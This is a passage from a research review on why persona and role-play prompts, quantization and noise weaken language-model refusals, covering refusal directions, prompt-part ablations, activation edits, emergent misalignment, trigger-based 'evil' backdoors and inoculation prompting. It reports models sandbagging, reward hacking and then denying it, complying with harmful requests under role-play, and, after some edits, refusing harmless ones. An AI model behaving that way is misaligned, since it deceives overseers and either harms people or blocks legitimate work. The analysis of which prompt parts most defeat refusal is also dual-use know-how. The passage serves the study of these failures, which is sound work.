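Gemma refused as often when quantized to 3 bits as it had originally, but almost stopped refusing at 2 bits. LLaMA refused more often at 3 bits than it had originally, even though it now answered 12% of the requests it used to refuse. Counting only the refusals that turned into compliance would have missed this overall increase.

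A sudden drop doesn't prove that safety is unusually delicate. Suppose a model prefers refusing to complying by a margin *m*, and a disturbance adds random error of typical size *s* to that preference. Then

share of refusals lost = Φ(−*m*/*s*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *s* is a quarter of *m*, the model loses almost no refusals. Doubling *s* takes the loss to 2%, doubling it again takes it to 16%, and a third doubling takes it to 31%. The disturbance grows steadily, but refusal seems fine until it suddenly isn't. An exam can decline more smoothly because its questions have many different margins, whereas the blatantly harmful requests in a safety test may all have similar ones.

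In this simple account the loss can't exceed 50%, so it doesn't explain models that stop refusing altogether. One reason may be that a refusal has to say something specific, while almost any other text counts as a failure to refuse. Peng and colleagues detected refusals by looking for stock phrases. They report that the models' output was still fluent when refusals had disappeared, but fluent text can be useless to someone asking for harmful instructions.

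### A test for selective damage

To find out whether a disturbance harms refusal in particular, an experimenter can plot the loss of refusal against the loss of general ability as the dose rises. For each dose *a*,

refusal lost = 1 − *R*(*a*)/*R*(0)

ability lost = [*A*(0) − *A*(*a*)] / [*A*(0) − *g*],

where *R* is the share of harmful requests refused, *A* is accuracy on an unrelated exam and *g* is the accuracy expected from guessing. If both decline together, the points lie along the diagonal. If refusal goes first, they rise above it.

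Under random steering, Llama-3.1-8B lost 4.6% of its refusals and less than one percentage point of exam accuracy. If it started at 65% on four-option questions, where guessing scores 25%, it lost less than 1/(65 − 25), or 2.5%, of its accuracy above chance. In this one rough comparison, refusals fell proportionally more than exam ability, but not dramatically more.

Kadadekar found much larger gaps among 45 quantized models. In nine of them, refusal fell by 12 to 68 points while a text-quality score, which compares a model's wording with reference answers, fell by no more than 2 points. In the worst case, the score rose by 8.5 points. Quantization is unlikely to have made that model more able, so the score may have missed real damage. A test with right and wrong answers would be more convincing.

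Refusal should be compared with a harmless habit from the same stage of training, such as keeping to a requested format. Developers add refusal near the end of training, and other habits added then might be just as easy to disrupt. Even a large gap between refusal and exam accuracy therefore wouldn't show that safety is unusually fragile. These invented figures show how the results would differ at a single dose.

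| What the disturbance damages | Ability lost | Format-keeping lost | Refusal lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Late habits | 3% | 30% | 30% |
| Refusal in particular | 3% | 3% | 30% |

Choosing a harmless habit that breaks at the same amount of noise as refusal would guarantee the second result. It is better to match the two habits before applying any noise, by how reliably the model follows each one and how strongly it prefers the right first token to the alternative. Kaya cites work by Razan and Shivam, who found that rounding breaks a model's weakest refusals, so the strength of that preference seems sensible to match.

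Ong and colleagues measured 67 behaviours, which would be a good place to look for candidates. They found that the size of a side effect depends mostly on the behaviour affected rather than the one being steered, so some behaviours are easier to move than others.

A harmless refusal might be the closest match. Nikolić and colleagues trained models to refuse mathematics questions, and an experimenter could train one to refuse both mathematics and harmful requests, using the same number of examples for each. If noise broke both kinds of refusal equally, the harmfulness of the requests would not explain the failure.

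Refusal can also fall because the model has become readier to say yes to everything, with no loss in its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Signal detection theory separates the two with a measure of discrimination,

*d′* = *z*(share of harmful requests refused) − *z*(share of harmless requests refused),

where *z* converts a share into the matching point on a normal curve. Kaya's results for Llama-3.2-3B show why this is useful. After rounding, unfulfilled jailbreak prompts rose from 55.0% to 65.2%, and refusals of harmless requests in the same style rose from 9.5% to 15.2%. Treating the unfulfilled prompts as refusals, *d′* went from 1.44 to 1.42. The rounded model refused more of everything and was no better at telling the two apart. A disturbance that really impaired harm recognition would push *d′* towards zero.

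### Specially fragile, or just a thin habit?

Much of the evidence fits the view that refusal is a thin habit. Qi and colleagues, whom Kaya cites, found that it is concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply, so a small disturbance there can greatly change the rest. Behaviour unrelated to safety training can be fragile too. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added Gaussian noise to the weights of models that had been prompted or fine-tuned to underperform on tests. The models often did considerably better, apparently because the noise disrupted the instruction or habit of failing more than the underlying skills.

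Further training seems to cover up refusal in a similar way. In *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs*, Wang argues that this training masks a model's safety mechanisms without erasing them, and describes a lightweight way to restore them. If that is right, a model that has stopped refusing may still have most of what it needs in order to refuse.

There is less evidence that safety is fragile in a way that other capabilities are not. Kadadekar identified the neurons that respond most differently to harmful and harmless prompts and found that they had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons. But this was true whether or not a model lost its tendency to refuse, so it doesn't explain the loss.

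Safety seems much more vulnerable to some disturbances than to others of the same size. *AsFT* (2025) describes the safety basin as narrow because a model's weights can move only a little way in the direction of harmful fine-tuning before the model becomes unsafe, but much further in the direction that safety training moved them. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that deleting a chosen set of weights sharply reduced harmful output, while deleting a random set of the same size changed neither harmfulness nor general ability. None of these experiments compared refusal with a matched harmless habit, so they don't show whether refusal is especially fragile or only as fragile as any other shallowly learned habit.

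If noise disrupts thin habits, it could also disrupt a role. Some of the models Tice and colleagues tested underperformed only because a prompt told them to, and noise weakened that effect too. Peng and colleagues found that slightly perturbing a model's weights made existing jailbreak prompts much less successful. A model that is told it is drunk and also given noise might therefore break fewer rules than one that is only told it is drunk, because the noise would make it worse at playing the role.

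## What changes inside a model when a role reverses a refusal?

If refusal is a shallow learned behavior, a role could suppress it without changing how the model represents harm. Researchers can test this by comparing a model's activations on the same harmful request with and without the role. This comparison is better at showing whether the model still represents the request as harmful than at showing why it complies.

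### From one refusal direction to several

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found a single direction in each that controlled refusal. Removing it made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

In later work, Wollschläger and colleagues, whom Chowdhury and colleagues cite, found several independent directions that each control refusal, so measuring along one can miss what happens along the others. Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal direction also depends on which token the researcher reads.

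At the last token of the request, the models' activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model answered it. At the last token before the reply, which follows the formatting that marks the end of the user's message, the activations grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. Deleting that formatting made models refuse far fewer harmful requests, so the decision to refuse seems to form partly at those formatting tokens.

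Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal reading but left the harm reading high. Training a model to comply with harmful requests also left the harm reading largely unchanged. If fine-tuning on drunk messages has the same effect, the models that Shetty and colleagues trained this way may still have represented harmful requests as harmful even when they answered them.

Steering along the harmfulness direction gives stronger evidence for separate directions than steering along the refusal direction does. When Zhao and colleagues asked whether a harmless request could cause harm, steering along the refusal direction left the answer at "No". But "No" is a refusal-like word, and Zhao and colleagues later suggested that the refusal direction may mostly trigger such words. Steering along it could therefore have kept the answer at "No" whatever the model had judged. Steering along the harmfulness direction,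 which normally makes a model refuse, changed the answer to "Certainly", which a push towards refusal words could not have done.

### Taking a role-play prompt apart

To study role-play, Chowdhury and colleagues wrote four prompts, each casting the model as a professional with a work-related reason to discuss the request. Each prompt contained a role that told the model who it was, a scenario that presented the request as part of that character's work, and instructions, placed after the request, that set out the task and the form of the answer. The complete prompts lowered refusal rates in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The rates had ranged from 41.0% to 99.4%, depending on the model and the set of requests, and fell to between 0% and 10.4%.

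They then tested all eight combinations of the three parts. The table gives averages for three of the models.

| Parts present | Refused | Harmful answer | Other reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 13.9% | 8.1% |
| Role | 73.3% | 17.7% | 9.0% |
| Scenario | 64.0% | 19.3% | 16.7% |
| Instructions | 64.6% | 26.4% | 9.0% |
| Role and scenario | 23.6% | 50.5% | 25.8% |
| Role and instructions | 40.3% | 50.9% | 8.8% |
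| Scenario and instructions | 23.7% | 65.8% | 10.5% |
| All three | 4.4% | 80.2% | 15.4% |

Of the role, the scenario and the instructions, the role mattered least. Adding it alone raised harmful answers by less than 4 points. Averaged over the four combinations of the other two parts (neither, either one, or both), adding the role raised harmful answers by about 18 points, compared with 27 for the scenario and 31 for the instructions.

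With the fourth model included, adding the role to the other two parts raised harmful answers by 12.4 points. Even that figure is unreliable, because the judge marked 9,302 of 58,496 replies as uncertain. Depending on how the uncertain and borderline replies are relabelled, the role's contribution could range from −26.5 to 46.3 points. Adding the scenario to the instructions, or the instructions to the scenario, would still have raised harmful answers under the least favourable relabelling.

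A drunk persona prompt usually contains more than a role. It may also describe a situation and include instructions on how to write, and these additions could cause much of the effect that people attribute to the drunkenness.

The parts also reinforced each other. If each one added a fixed amount to the log odds of a harmful answer, as evidence does in the equation that Bigelow and colleagues used, all three together would raise the rate from 13.9% to about 41%. The rate actually reached 80.2%. This calculation is rough because it uses rates averaged over different models and prompts.

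Permission can explain why the parts reinforce each other, since a job title justifies little without a task to go with it. But impairment could also produce this effect, if a model can cope with one confusing passage but not three. Replacing each missing part with neutral text of the same length would help distinguish the two explanations, but none of the eight combinations includes such filler.

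### Following the harm signal to the start of the answer

To see what the role-play prompts did inside the models, Chowdhury and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one that matched it in topic, grammatical form and kind of output. They averaged the activations for harmful and harmless requests separately, once over the request itself and once over the formatting tokens that introduce the model's answer.

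Let *r* be the average for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones when there is no role-play, and let *δ* be the same difference when both requests sit inside a role-play prompt. Then

score = (*δ* · *r*) / (*r* · *r*).

A score of 1 means role-play left the difference at full strength along its original direction, and 0 means nothing remains along that direction. For example, if *r* is (4, 0) and *δ* is (1, 2), the score is 4/16, or 0.25. The new difference, *δ*, is still more than half as long as *r*, but most of it is in a different direction.

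The table shows the average scores in the last quarter of each model's layers, for one of the two sets of requests. It covers only requests that the model refused without role-play, and separates those it answered with role-play from those it still refused.

| Model | At the request, refusal reversed | At the request, refusal kept | At the answer, refusal reversed | At the answer, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
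| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.76 | – | 0.07 | – |

Qwen3-14B has no figures for kept refusals because it stopped refusing altogether. The low scores at the answer reflect both a smaller difference and a change in its direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference at the answer shrank to 29% of its usual length and had a cosine similarity of 0.47 with the original. At the request, its length was 99% of usual and its cosine similarity was 0.81.

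Even when the model still refused, role-play removed about 70% of the signal at the start of the answer (last column of the table). Most of the weakening is therefore compatible with refusal, and a reversal is associated with a further drop from about 0.3 to about 0.1. Some prompts had only a few kept refusals to average, but the gap remained when Chowdhury and colleagues dropped prompts with fewer than 20 kept refusals and measured both groups against the same reference direction.

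The requests that the model still refused suggest that a low score just before the reply reflects more than the model's compliance. Activations at that point reflect whether the model is about to refuse, but if the score measured only that, these requests should have scored close to 1, and they did not.

### Putting the signal back

To test whether the lost signal affects behaviour, Chowdhury and colleagues added it back at the start of the answer:

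*h′* = *h* + *a*(*r* − *δ*),

where *h* is the activations and *a* is the strength of the edit. At the best settings this restored refusal completely for several prompts. Removing *r* from prompts without role-play had the opposite effect, and in the most extreme case 96.8% of harmful requests no longer got a refusal.

These results probably overstate how well the method works, because Chowdhury and colleagues built and tested the edits on the same requests. The edits' effects also varied widely. In Qwen3-14B, the best edit raised refusals by 99.2 points for one role-play prompt and by 0.2 for another.

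It is also unclear whether the edit strengthened the model's recognition of harm, its tendency to refuse, or both. The edit worked best around layer 10 in Llama-3.1-8B, and *HARC* reports that the directions for harmfulness and refusal in that model are most alike around layer 12 and separate only in later layers.

Chowdhury and colleagues also tested edits that removed the effect of one part of the prompt, using 258 requests they had not used to build the edits. Moving the activations towards their average without the scenario cut harmful answers by 13.2 to 71.7 percentage points, depending on the model, but it also made the models refuse more harmless requests. These refusals rose by 33.5 points in Llama-3.1-8B and by 87.4 points in Gemma-2-9B, from 1.2% to 88.6%. Gemma-2-9B's refusals of harmful requests rose by less, 74.6 points.

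That side effect would make the edit a poor defence. It also weakens the inference that the scenario had cut a link between recognising harm and refusing. Restoring that link should make refusal depend on harm again, but Gemma refused nearly everything.

Chowdhury and colleagues made more precise edits in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They replaced the outputs of three heads with the outputs those heads gave without the scenario. Harmful answers fell by 56.2 points, and replacing the outputs of random groups of heads did not have the same effect. General damage would be hard to undo by changing so few heads, so this result is evidence against the broadest form of impairment.

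The experiments did not establish what the three heads do. One hypothesis was that the heads respond to whether a prompt asks the model to act out an activity or analyse it. Swapping the heads' outputs between these two kinds of prompt reduced harmful answers by 44 to 59 points. But swapping them between differently worded requests for analysis also changed the answers, so the heads may respond to wording as much as to meaning.

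### How the averages could mislead

A language model processes text from left to right, so the activations at a request can't be affected by anything after it. The instructions, the most powerful part of the role-play prompts, came after the request, so they could not have lowered the score there, however much they confused the model. The score of 0.75 to 0.80 therefore shows only that the text before the request did little to hide the harm. Asking the model about harm after it has processed the whole prompt would avoid this problem.

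The score at the answer is also ambiguous because it is a difference between two averages, which shrinks if harmful requests start to look harmless or if harmless requests start to look harmful. The second is plausible here because the role-play prompts put even innocent requests in a threatening setting. When the scenario and instructions were present, the judge found harmful content in 32% to 43% of replies to *harmless* requests, depending on the model. The models apparently followed the prompt's theme instead of the request, which looks more like following a script than like damage.

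Other replies to harmless requests look more like damage. With one prompt, the judge marked 57.4% of Llama's replies as repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant, and with another it marked 81.8% of Gemma's. But the judge saw only the original request, not the role-play around it, so a reply that stayed in character could have seemed irrelevant.

A model can retain just as much information about harm when the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests shrinks. For example, if the difference falls from 10 to 1 while the spread within each group falls from 2 to 0.2, a detector could separate the two groups as well as before. Zhao and colleagues also report that the harmfulness direction varies between kinds of risk, so a single average may suit some requests badly.

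The prompts also differed in whether they had a system message, a line of instructions placed before the user's text. Those without role-play began with a standard one and the role-play prompts had none, so some of the change in the scores could come from removing it. This is probably not the main cause, because Gemma showed the same pattern and its format doesn't allow system messages in either condition. The test of the eight combinations kept the system message constant.

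A bigger limitation for understanding drunk personas is that all four roles were competent professionals. An analyst has a reason to discuss something dangerous and isn't expected to have poor judgement. Being drunk might excuse discussing it, but isn't a reason to. The same measurements might give quite different results for a character who is supposed to be confused.

### Different attacks leave different traces

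*HARC*, by Chua and colleagues, compares a well-known persona prompt with two attacks that disguise the request. The table shows the measurements for successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Attack | Harm reading before the reply | Refusal reading before the reply | During the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | High | Suppressed | Both strong |
| Rewriting the request | Suppressed | High | Both strong |
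| Hiding the request in code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Both moderate |

In this comparison, disguises stopped the model from recognising harm, but the persona did not. Even after a disguise had worked, the model seemed to recognise harmful content while writing it. Chua and colleagues think this recognition comes too late, because the prompt has already committed the model to complying.

The rewriting attack is a problem for that account because it succeeded even though the refusal reading was high from the beginning. A high reading is evidently not enough to make a model refuse, so it is risky to treat a low one as the reason it complied.

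An earlier study seems to contradict the finding that personas leave recognition intact. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery reported that successful jailbreaks lowered the harm signal at the end of the prompt in most of the models they tested. Part of the disagreement may arise because they mislabelled a loss of refusal as a loss of recognition. They checked their harmfulness direction by showing that it made models refuse harmless questions, but a refusal direction would pass the same test.

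Even so, some models may not recognize harmful requests under a persona. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, by Bosco and Srinivasan, describes a harm detector that used the activations of RWKV-6, a model built differently from most chatbots. It flagged every plain harmful request, but none of the same requests inside a persona prompt. In two more conventional models, a detector trained only on plain requests flagged every *harmless* request inside a jailbreak template. A detector that still flags requests under role-play may therefore be reacting to the role-play. Chowdhury and colleagues avoided this problem by using pairs of requests with the same surrounding text.

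*HARC* couples the two readings before and during the reply, which made attacks on two models succeed less than a quarter as often. But the method also trains the model directly to write refusals to harmful requests, so the improvement could have come partly from ordinary refusal training. The result therefore doesn't confirm that a weak link between recognition and refusal was the problem.

### Why strengthening refusal was not enough

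The replies that Bosco and Srinivasan inspected suggest why they had to suppress the persona as well as strengthen refusal. On Falcon-Mamba-7B, strengthening refusal raised the number of replies that opened with a disclaimer from 13 to 169 out of 200. In at least 28 of those 169, the model then went on to comply.

Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that the model returns to the character as it writes. If they are right, the role weakens refusal at the start and also continues to shift the reply towards what the character would say, which fits the permission explanation better than one of simple impairment. But if the refusal direction mostly triggers refusal words, strengthening it would produce these same disclaimers even if the model had made no decision to refuse that the persona could then reverse.

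The effect was even clearer for a stronger persona attack on Mistral-7B.

| Change to the model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 97.0% |
| Strengthen refusal | 77.0% |
| Suppress the persona | 96.0% |
| Both | 5.0% |

This worked only when Bosco and Srinivasan made the changes at the output of the attention heads, where the persona and refusal directions were almost at right angles (cosine similarity −0.02). In the running total to which every layer adds its output, the cosine was 0.76, and the same two changes left the attack success rate at 100%. The overlap between the directions explains at least part of this failure. If two directions have cosine *c*, removing one also removes a share *c*² of anything added along the other. At 0.76, suppressing the persona therefore cancels about 58% of the added refusal.

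That positive cosine is odd because it means the role-play text moved the running total *towards* refusal. Bosco and Srinivasan found the same in Llama-3.1-8B, but Chua and colleagues found that a persona prompt suppressed refusal in that model. The two studies used different prompts and read different layers, which may explain these different results. The disagreement is still a reason not to assume that a direction means the same thing wherever researchers measure it.

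The double repair also doesn't generalize well. It lowered the success rate of ordinary role-play on Mistral-7B only from 86.0% to 51.0%, and it failed in two models with other architectures. If roles generally worked by adding one persona direction, the repair should have been easier to reproduce.

### A second persona that still objected

Another way to find out whether a model has kept its judgement is to have a second persona review its answers. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, trained such a persona into a small set of extra weights, which are off while the model answers and switched on for the review. During the review, the persona has access to the model's internal activations.

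Dietz and colleagues first tested a second persona on a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and to deny doing so. The second persona flagged 96.6% of the bad answers, while the model without it admitted to none. They then used jailbreaks, including role-play, on two other models. In 30 attacks aimed only at the main persona, the second persona never approved a harmful answer.

This suggests that the attacks left the model able to recognise harm, whatever they did to the main persona. But with no failures in 30 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. There may also have been fewer than 30 real tests, because an attempt counted as a failure only if the main persona had also produced something harmful.

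The second persona also had an easier task because it could read the finished answer, where harmful instructions are easy to spot. Dietz and colleagues tried to estimate how much the reviews relied on such visible clues. They mismatched prompts and answers, which reduced accuracy by 9.2 points. They attributed 4.5 of those points to surface clues and 4.7 to the model's knowledge of its own reasoning. The experiment did not involve jailbreaks, but it suggests that reading the text explains a good part of the reviewer's success.

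The second persona was also vulnerable to role-play. When an automated attacker targeted it directly, it gave in after about four attempts on average, usually to a story about hypnosis. Adding a short sentence in which the reviewer notes that it is being jailbroken protected one model through 50 further attempts but made no difference to the other. Since a single sentence could protect the first model, the hypnosis story seems not to have disabled its judgement.

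### A broken link or a granted exception?

Most of this evidence makes it unlikely that roles work mainly by stopping a model from recognising harm. The remaining explanation is a weak connection between recognising harm and refusing, which need not be a sign of damage. A useful model has to answer some requests that it recognises as dangerous, such as a nurse's question about lethal doses or a novelist's question about how a character would commit a murder. Developers want context to override the usual refusal in such cases, and a role-play prompt may exploit that exception. The signal at the start of the answer would then be low because the model had treated the request as allowed.

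One result from Chowdhury and colleagues fits this interpretation. They let Qwen3-14B reason before answering the role-play prompts. If a role only broke an automatic link between recognising harm and refusing, reasoning might restore refusal by letting the model identify the danger before it answered. But the model still refused only 0.5% of one set of harmful requests and 0.1% of the other. Harmful answers to the first set fell from 97.4% to 91.6%, mostly because more replies were neither harmful nor refusals. However, a role that impaired the model's judgement more broadly could also have impaired its reasoning.

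A better test would keep the role and withdraw the permission. An experimenter could add a sentence in which the character's employer strictly forbids sharing such material, and compare its effect with that of an irrelevant sentence of the same length. If the role works by granting permission, the prohibition should bring back refusals and raise the score at the start of the answer. If the role has damaged the link, the prohibition should have little more effect than the irrelevant sentence, even in a model that can still explain why the request is dangerous.

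## Is the misbehaviour a learned script?

If a model treats some roles as exceptions to its usual refusals, it must have learned which roles qualify, most likely from its training text. Novels, forums and news reports link kinds of people to how they behave and how others react to them. A model has to learn both patterns to predict such text well, and a persona prompt that mentions drinking makes them relevant to the text that follows.

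Expecting misconduct is different from excusing it. People expect a villain to do harm but don't excuse it, and they would excuse a delirious patient for almost anything but don't expect him to plan a burglary. A model playing a drunk character could break rules because drunk people misbehave in stories, whether or not the stories excuse them. The permission explanation covers both possibilities, but most of the evidence so far concerns expectation.

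### A repertoire of characters

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gave the best-known early version of this view. A chatbot's developers place a description of a helpful assistant before the user's words, and the model continues the text as that character probably would. With a different description, the same process produces a different character. The training text supplies "a vast repertoire of archetypes", such as the rejected lover and the rogue AI.

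The model never settles on one character. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the player asks the model to think of an object. If the player gives up and requests the answer twice, the model may name two different objects that both fit its earlier replies, so it can't have chosen one at the start. With roles, it keeps a weighted mixture of characters that fit the conversation so far. In symbols,

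*p*(reply | prompt) = Σ *p*(*c* | prompt) × *p*(reply | prompt, *c*),

where the sum runs over characters *c*. Suppose the ordinary assistant complies with a harmful request 2% of the time and a drunk character 50%. A persona prompt that gives the drunk character 80% of the weight would raise compliance to 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 2%, or about 40%. Here the prompt changes only the weights. Impairment would change what each character does, so that even the ordinary assistant complied more often. The formula can't settle the matter by itself, because nobody observes the weights, and there is some character who would do almost anything.

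Shanahan and colleagues were mainly discussing models before safety training. Their account explains why a model can write like a drunk person, but not why safety training fails to stop it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the account to finished chatbots, arguing that later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant. On this view, refusing is one of the Assistant's habits, and a persona prompt may weaken that habit by moving the model towards another character.

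In that case, a model might refuse less when playing any character, even a sober gardener. A harmless character like this would therefore be a useful control in tests of a drunk persona.

The most direct way to show that models learn behaviour from text is to change the text they train on. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Tice and colleagues added more descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining text. The resulting assistants behaved worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI improved behaviour. Nobody seems to have tried this with stories about drunk people.

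Marks and colleagues also describe something much like impairment. Certain nonsense strings make models comply with harmful requests, although gibberish doesn't suggest any particular kind of person. They think these strings corrupt the model's portrayal of the Assistant, and compare this to changing a character by "intoxicating the story's author". A drunk author may write badly even when the character is sober. A persona prompt might similarly impair the model's portrayal, or it might ask for a character who behaves badly, which an unimpaired model can portray well.

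Researchers disagree about how much of a model's behaviour its characters explain. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the underlying model has goals of its own. A forum post, *are we aligning the model or just its mask*, applies their account to three alignment techniques and finds that the effect of each depends on whether the underlying model has such goals. Anthropic's *persona selection model* raises the worry that longer training after the text-prediction stage could make models less like characters. If so, learned scripts might matter less in current models than in the older ones Shetty and colleagues tested.

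### From bad advice to bad character

Fine-tuning experiments suggest that a model trained on one habit of a character can pick up the whole character. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers in one field at a time, such as health or car maintenance, but not when they trained it on correct advice. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

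Wang and colleagues looked for what had changed using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active on any given text. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that controlled misconduct most strongly. The strongest was active mainly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering the original GPT-4o towards this "toxic persona" feature made it misbehave, and steering the misaligned models away from it improved their behaviour. The feature was also strongly active on jailbreaks that ask a model to adopt a persona.

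Bad advice and persona jailbreaks therefore seem to draw on the same learned characters. This supports the idea that the misbehaviour is a learned script, but doesn't show that the script excuses it, since people usually condemn toxic characters. Six of the other nine features may be more relevant to whether it does, because they respond to sarcasm or related styles such as understatement. Readers don't take a satirist's bad advice seriously, so a model may have learned that harmful text is acceptable when nobody means it. Wang and colleagues didn't test this interpretation.

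Damage to refusal is unlikely to have caused these results. Wang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the standard version. In a model misaligned by training on insecure code, about 35 steps of training on secure code reduced misconduct to 0.1%. This quick recovery suggests that the model still had what it needed to behave well, although it could instead have relearned a shallow habit.

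Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the source of such features in four open models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text related to those features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. If the misbehaviour is a learned script, its source should look like this, but a document that activates a feature may not have helped create it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) strengthens the case by identifying the relevant persona directions before any harmful training, so they can't be by-products of that training.

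*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers an explanation closer to impairment, in which harmful training damages a model's ability to keep different personas apart. The paper proposes a good test, which is to fine-tune a model on harmful data while also training it to keep answering questionnaires as before when it plays other personas. If the Assistant still turned harmful, the misconduct wouldn't require this damage.

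### Misconduct without lost ability

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, compared training on bad advice with training on bad character. They had GPT-5 answer ordinary questions about health, careers and cars as an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating assistant, and trained two smaller models on the answers. They also trained the same models on wrong-advice data from Wang and colleagues.

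Training on the evil character produced strong misconduct but left scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, almost unchanged. Training on wrong advice lowered the scores but produced almost no misconduct. General impairment therefore can't easily explain the misconduct. The lower scores may not reflect a real loss of ability, however, because a model that has learned to give wrong answers will do badly on an exam.

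The new characters also made the models easier to jailbreak. Su and colleagues wrote prompts to suit each character and counted how many of 100 malicious instructions the models gave usable help with.

| Character | Llama-3.1-8B before training | Llama-3.1-8B after | Qwen2.5-14B before training | Qwen2.5-14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 1% | 76% | 0% | 81% |
| Sycophantic | 0% | 56% | 0% | 45% |
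| Hallucinating | 0% | 72% | 0% | 81% |

A simple script account does not easily explain the hallucinating assistant, whose training examples called for confident fabrication, not malice, yet which helped about as often as the evil one. Disregard for truth and disregard for rules may belong to the same kind of character, or training on thousands of answers in *any* strange voice may weaken refusal. Training a cheerful or pedantic assistant in the same way would help distinguish these explanations.

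Su and colleagues also trained models to be evil only after a trigger, such as a rare word, using 500 examples with the trigger and 500 without. With the trigger and a suitable prompt, Llama helped with 89% of the malicious instructions and Qwen with 95%. Without the trigger, Llama refused 95% and Qwen refused 97%. The weights were the same in both conditions, so permanent damage from fine-tuning can't explain the difference.

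### Requesting bad behaviour during training

In inoculation prompting, trainers keep the bad examples in a dataset but add an instruction that makes the bad behaviour expected, then test the model without that instruction. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) trained models on code that cheated by passing only the test shown in the prompt. When the training prompts asked for such code, the models later cheated less and solved more problems correctly. The method also reduced flattery, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading cue.

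Marks and colleagues explain this by analogy with a child who plays a bully in a school play. Praise for the performance teaches the child to act, whereas praise for real bullying would teach the child to bully. Similarly, writing insecure code on request is not evidence of malice, so learning to do it gives the model no reason to become malicious.

A less psychological explanation is that training changes a model less when the model already gives the example a high probability. The example's surprise is −ln *p*, where *p* is that probability, so an instruction that raises *p* from 1% to 60% lowers the surprise from 4.6 to 0.5. Consistent with this, Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that produced more bad behaviour before training generally worked better as inoculation, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, the instructions worked even though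 none of them made the model cheat before training.

The meaning of the instruction matters. Unrelated instructions, such as one to avoid a particular programming language, worked much worse in experiments by Wichers and colleagues. *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), compared a prompt describing a model whose code often has subtle errors with a placebo, a very similar prompt that didn't mention errors. Only the first prompt prevented emergent misalignment.

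Permission isn't necessary, though. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets. That prompt makes bad behaviour unsurprising without allowing or excusing it. It even worked on a dataset that had made GPT-4.1 misaligned but contained only harmless, unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. To test whether excuses have a separate effect, an experimenter could train on the same bad examples with two descriptions of a drunk assistant, one that excuses its behaviour and one that holds it fully responsible. The two descriptions would have to make the examples equally likely before training.

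Researchers also disagree about what inoculated models have learned. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide misalignment behind triggers in the context, and cites Riché and nielsrolf, who criticise inoculation results on similar grounds. A model may learn to misbehave only when a prompt resembles the training instructions. Tan and colleagues found that even the prompt "You write secure code" could bring misconduct back in a model inoculated against the effects of insecure code. A learned script also depends on context, but a model can learn which contexts to misbehave in without learning that misbehaviour is allowed there.

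One later result is weak evidence that asking for a performance makes models more likely to misbehave. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), inoculation prompts often failed to make untrained models misbehave, possibly because the models refused. The most effective of ten rewordings asked the model to "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor." Because it was the best of ten, its success could be partly luck. Testing many pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they ask for a performance would settle whether the request has an effect.

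### Changing the drug's reputation

If a persona works through a script, its effect should depend on what people believe about the drug. Alioto tested this in people by comparing those who expected alcohol with those who expected marijuana. The nearest equivalent for models is Doudkin's comparison of four drugs, but it measured science scores rather than harmful compliance. Most of the tests below are proposals, and none has published results for drunk personas.

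An experimenter could start with characters that separate expectation from excuse.

| Character | Do people expect rule-breaking? | Do people excuse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Drunk guest | Yes | Partly |
| Con artist | Yes | No |
| Delirious patient | No | Yes |
| Sober gardener | No | No |

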